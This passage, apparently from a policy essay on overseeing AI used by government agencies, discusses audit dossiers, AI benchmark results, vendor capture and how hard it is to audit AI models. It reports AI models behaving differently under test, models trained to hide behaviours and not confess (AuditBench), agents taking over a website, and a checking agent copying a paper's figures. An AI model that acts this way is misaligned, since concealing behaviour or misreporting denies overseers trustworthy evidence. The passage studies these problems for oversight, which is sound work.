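When an AI system helps make an agency's decision, some of the reasons lie in numbers inside the model that nobody can yet interpret reliably. Caputo first proposes a "Model and System Dossier", which would become part of the record that courts review. The agency would have to document what the system is for, where its data came from, how often it errs and for which groups of people, how testers tried to make it fail, and which official is responsible for it. It would also record whether a person reviews each output, and whether that person ever disagrees. The dossier would need to be more thorough for a system that recommends refusing benefits than for one that sorts the post.

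Caputo also wants agencies to follow new procedures when a system changes materially. Requiring a full public consultation for every software update would make these systems too hard to change, but an update can amount to a new rule. Suppose an update cuts the share of disability claims a tool recommends approving from 62 to 54 per cent, though the law has not changed. The agency would have to update the dossier, give notice and explain the effect it expected. The duty could also apply if the overall rate stayed at 62 per cent while approvals rose for younger claimants and fell for older ones. Agencies would no doubt argue about what counts as material, since Caputo offers factors to consider and no fixed threshold.

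His third proposal would give agencies a reason to comply. If an agency audited its AI system to a set standard, and an independent body verified this, judges would presume the technical part of the agency's decision was reasonable. A challenger could still win by finding a specific flaw, such as a bias the audit missed. Caputo calls this "deference to audit", to distinguish it from the older practice of deferring to an agency because of its expertise.

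These are mostly procedures, which Caputo admits is odd in an article about how procedure stifles government. He replies that one audit can serve many decisions. A more serious problem is that the agency would compile the dossier about itself. The officials who misled the Australian Ombudsman about Robodebt could have written a misleading dossier too, and under Caputo's scheme the court might have trusted them because of it. The proposal therefore depends heavily on whether the independent verifiers can test the system themselves.

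### How well AI checks other people's work

Attorneys at the US Labor Department spend more than six months each year comparing the states' unemployment insurance laws. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) asked three AI tools 1,647 yes-or-no questions based on this comparison. A Stanford tool, which some of the researchers had helped to build, agreed with the attorneys 83 per cent of the time. When the researchers examined the disagreements, they found that the attorneys had missed many provisions, including laws in five states that support people starting their own businesses. After correcting for these omissions, they put the tool's accuracy at 92 per cent.

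Two commercial tools, Lexis+ AI and Westlaw AI, did much worse, scoring 64 and 58 per cent on a test where answering yes to everything would have scored 50. The researchers did not recheck these apparent mistakes in the same way, so the tools' true scores may be somewhat higher.

AI can also apply a rule more faithfully than judges do. In an earlier experiment, 61 US federal judges had to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law governed a car accident. The victim's pain and suffering damages were $750,000, which Kansas law would have capped at $250,000. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, gave the same case to GPT-5. It chose the correct state's law every time, while the judges did so 52 per cent of the time, close to chance. Neither the model nor the judges favoured the more sympathetic party.

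Posner and Saran caution that some of the judges were applying a standard that leaves room for judgement, and that a judge who departs from the letter of the law may be trying to reach a just result. The Dutch courts kept to their harsh reading of the childcare benefit rules for years, and a machine that never departs from a settled reading might have applied it for longer.

When the records are complete, AI can do checks that would otherwise take many people. According to *PaperRepro* (2026), it took 347 researchers to reproduce 110 social science papers. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the original data and code from 54 studies. The better agent got 93.4 per cent of 221 tasks right, and it repaired broken code without help.

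Ten of those tasks were impossible because data or code were missing, and the right answer was to say so. The agent did this every time when it had only the files. When it also had the published paper, it did so only 63.3 per cent of the time, and otherwise tended to copy the paper's own figure. Ten tasks are a small sample, but the result should worry an overseer, because an AI system that checks an agency's decision will usually have the agency's conclusion in front of it. Having the system do the calculation before it sees the conclusion would be a sensible precaution.

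The party under audit can influence the result in other ways. In *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026), Dong, Zhang and Zheng had an AI agent check 133 figures and tables in 36 papers for a 2026 conference, after each paper's authors had declared which results their code could reproduce. Human reviewers approved 20 of the agent's complaints, and the authors dealt with all 20. But the declarations affected which code the agent ran and whether it asked for corrections. That is reasonable when some data are confidential, but a company with something to hide could declare its most doubtful results impossible to reproduce. Dong and colleagues also cite a test of a different AI reviewer, which gave papers better assessments after someone rewrote the authors' explanations but not the papers.

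*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) also tested how well AI models judge compliance with the EU's AI Act. Legal experts scored 120 extracts from technical documents about fictional AI systems, from 1 (very probably non-compliant) to 5 (very probably compliant). Gemini 2.5 Pro came within one point of the median expert on 113 of them. Another model, o3 mini, scored 54 per cent of the extracts higher than the median expert did and under 2 per cent lower, so a regulator relying on it would often have been more lenient than the experts. The experts sometimes disagreed with each other too, and gave one extract scores of 1, 5 and 5.

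These models are from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. But the exercise covered only whether a document described a compliant system, and an inspector also has to check whether the system matches the document. Most of this evidence has the same limit. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that agents reviewing student projects reliably caught technical problems but missed problems of interpretation and context.

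People who kept records used to have a large advantage because few others had the means to read them. With AI, a campaign group or a committee's staff can now read them too. But an overseer still needs a right to see the records and some way to check them against reality. Boeing had not submitted the documents describing its more powerful flight-control software to the aviation regulator, so reading faster would not have helped the regulator find them.

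### Tools from the companies under oversight

The strongest AI models an overseer could use come from companies it may have to investigate. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a study of ways to find hidden behaviour in AI models, used an Anthropic model to investigate versions of Meta's Llama. Several of the researchers worked at Anthropic. A regulator that used the same investigator on Anthropic's models would be relying on one of the company's products to find fault with another.

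A company could in principle make its model favor its own products, but there are more ordinary risks. Models with similar training may miss the same things. The supplier might raise its prices, withdraw the model or replace it halfway through an inquiry. The regulator might also have to send one company's secrets to a competitor's computers.

Caputo calls the general problem vendor capture. He recommends contracts that let the government audit the tools and switch suppliers, staff who can evaluate what they buy, and publicly developed AI for the most important functions. If a supplier claims trade secrecy, a court could order it to disclose the details in confidence.

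Much of this happened earlier at the Census Bureau, which lost the expertise to judge its contractors. The supplier may also be a company the regulator oversees, as when the SEC bought market data from a trading firm. An AI regulator could guard against this by running models from two rival companies on the same file and looking at where they disagree.

An oversight body could also plant errors to test whether an AI tool favors its maker. Suppose officials hide 50 faults in a set of documents and have the tool check them twice, first with its maker's name on them and then with a competitor's. If the tool finds 25 faults under its maker's name and 40 under the competitor's, officials know not to trust it to review its maker. Running this test takes some skill, but far less than building a frontier model.

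Open models, which anyone can download and run, remove some of a regulator's dependence on the model's maker. The regulator can keep its files on its own machines, and the maker can't change or withdraw the regulator's copy. However, the model still reflects the maker's training choices, and a weaker open model may miss what a stronger closed one is doing. Public computing would give a regulator somewhere to run an open model, and perhaps to train one, but the regulator would still need people who can do that work.

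How much this matters may depend on how good small models become. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi expect power to be less centralised if small, cheap models can do much of the work of large ones. The legal research tests offer some support, because the university's tool beat two commercial products on its narrow task. Its designers had built it to keep each provision with the definitions and cross-references it depends on. The tool still needed a language model to judge whether a provision was relevant, so a regulator could own most of such a tool and still have to rely on someone else's model.

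### Decades of track, months of software

Between 1850 and 1890, the length of American railways doubled about every nine and a half years. Computers also spread slowly through government. The Dutch student grants department started using them in the mid-1960s, and clerks were still typing in students' forms thirty years later. At the latest growth rate, the number of AI uses that US agencies report would double in about sixteen months, even by the lower of the two estimates. The comparison with railways is imperfect, because adding a chatbot to an inventory is much easier than laying a mile of track.

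AI's measured performance has also risen quickly. On a standard test of reproducing published research, introduced in 2024, the best agent at the time solved 19 per cent of the hardest tasks. Alizadeh and colleagues report that a 2025 model reached 51 per cent. Their own 2026 result was 93.4 per cent, but on a different test that left out studies with faulty code, so part of the last increase reflects easier material. Posner and Saran found that only older models followed the law less often than the judges, and remark that what was true of such models "just months ago" no longer is.

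Programmable Mutter's *Understanding AI as a social technology* notes that the debate about AI's pace has centred on two papers. *AI 2027* forecast that AI would soon speed up its own development, while *AI as Normal Technology* expected AI to spread over decades, as electricity did. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) thinks history supports a view between the two. He finds many rapid transitions, all of which institutions eventually absorbed. He proposes ways to tell whether AI is different, such as checking whether audits and incident reports reduce harm faster than it grows, and whether the law adapts within years or is overwhelmed within months.

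These are good questions, but Makrehchi's appeal to history offers little reassurance, because the technologies he cites took so long to bring under control. By his account, printing took decades. The United States created a federal railway commission sixteen years after the railway disaster at Revere, and Congress took another nineteen to give it clear power over rates.

The speed of AI development mostly makes the lessons of earlier technologies harder to follow. A boiler inspector could use what he learned as an apprentice for most of his career, while an AI evaluator may have to relearn much of her job every year. If a major model appeared every four months, a rule about one model that took three years to write would be nine models out of date. Rules about what developers must disclose would last longer. Rapid progress also helps overseers that can buy and test new tools.

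Learning from disasters may be a real exception. Governments have usually tightened their rules after an accident showed what was wrong. This could help with railways because trains a few years later could still fail in much the same way. If AI systems change greatly between accidents, a rule based on the last accident may do little to prevent another.

### When the thing inspected can act

An AI model may behave differently if its situation looks like a test, whereas a locomotive runs no more safely when an inspector is on the platform. An AI agent can also do things that nobody planned, as OpenAI's agents did when they took over a German website.

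An AI model can pick up a behaviour in training that nobody chose, so if it behaves differently during a test, investigators may have no one to question about why. In 2015 US regulators accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution properly only during the test. Researchers had exposed the difference by measuring the exhaust on ordinary roads. Investigators could question Volkswagen's engineers about the software because they had written it.

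The experiment with the Anthropic investigator gives some idea of how hard such behaviour is to find. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or having secret geopolitical loyalties, and then trained them not to confess. The investigator could question a model at length and then make ten guesses. It identified the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of its attempts. This rose to 58.0 per cent with the best extra tool, a second AI that wrote many varied passages for the model to continue.

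Repeating the investigation might not help much, because some behaviours were far easier to find than others. The investigator found one in 60 of 64 attempts and another, excessive deference to users, in 17. An overseer would also have to work out which of the ten guesses, if any, was correct. The investigator was a small model working within a tight limit, so a stronger one would probably do better, but a more capable model under investigation might also hide its behaviours better.

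Caputo hopes that AI will eventually be easier to examine than a human official. A claims examiner may not know why she refused a claim, and people often misreport their reasons. A researcher can look inside a model and can also rerun cases, as an auditor can with older software. So far, tools for looking inside models have been of limited use. In the same experiment, they helped somewhat with the easier models but did worse overall than better questioning.

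*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a more promising method. Auditors retrain a limited part of the model on a small, fixed set of examples, which can reveal hidden behaviour even if they do not know what triggers it. The method has worked only in controlled settings, and researchers still need to compare it with others. It requires changing the model, so an overseer that can only chat with the model could not use it.

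If a boiler holds its pressure in a test, an inspector can be fairly confident that it will hold the same pressure in use. An AI model's good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere, so an overseer also needs to see what the model does after release.

### Markets, bureaucracies and other summaries

Farrell and Shalizi think much of this discussion starts from the wrong comparison. They class AI with markets and bureaucracies, which condense more information than any person could handle into something people can act on. A price condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know about wheat, and a census category condenses a person's life into a box on a form. In their account, a language model condenses a huge amount of human writing. They developed the idea with two colleagues in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues,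 2025), which argues that it is a mistake to see such models mainly as intelligent agents.

Every summary leaves something out, and somebody usually gains from the omission. In nineteenth-century Chicago, dealers sorted grain into a few broad grades so buyers did not have to inspect each load. Warehouse owners learned to mix good grain with worse until the blend just qualified for a higher grade. Farmers felt cheated but struggled to explain how, because the system looked purely technical.

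The comparison exposes a weakness in Caputo's plans. He suggests that AI could group the comments on a proposed rule by issue so that officials could answer every group. If one of 700,000 comments came from a nurse who had noticed a side effect nobody else had reported, it would belong to no group, yet it might be the most valuable of all. Farrell and Shalizi point out that statistical models learn to do well on average at the expense of rare cases, and may give no sign that a case is unusual. An agency could have people read the comments that fit no group, but the software might put the nurse's comment in the wrong group without flagging any uncertainty.

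However, AI can be worse at rare cases than at common ones without being worse than the people it assists. The attorneys who compared unemployment laws had overlooked provisions that the Stanford tool found, and a tired clerk could easily miss the nurse's comment too. Farrell and Shalizi offer a "hesitant bet" that bureaucracies using AI will be harder to control than either enthusiasts hope or critics fear, but they do not set out to test their view against its rivals.

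Comparing AI to markets and bureaucracies seems to leave out AI's ability to take actions that a price cannot, such as breaking into a website. But markets do things that nobody intended, as the flash crash showed, and officials behave differently when someone is watching. Farrell and Shalizi describe how Chinese officials manipulated economic statistics because their superiors used the figures to judge them. An overseer of AI agents may therefore learn more from how governments supervised distant customs collectors than from how they regulated telegraph lines. Surprise visits and records that the collectors could not alter helped governments supervise them.

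Unlike officials, copies of the same AI model share their faults, much as the Robodebt debts shared one faulty method. An overseer who finds a fault in one copy has therefore found it in all of them, whereas inspectors who caught a dishonest collector in New York learned little about the collector in Boston.
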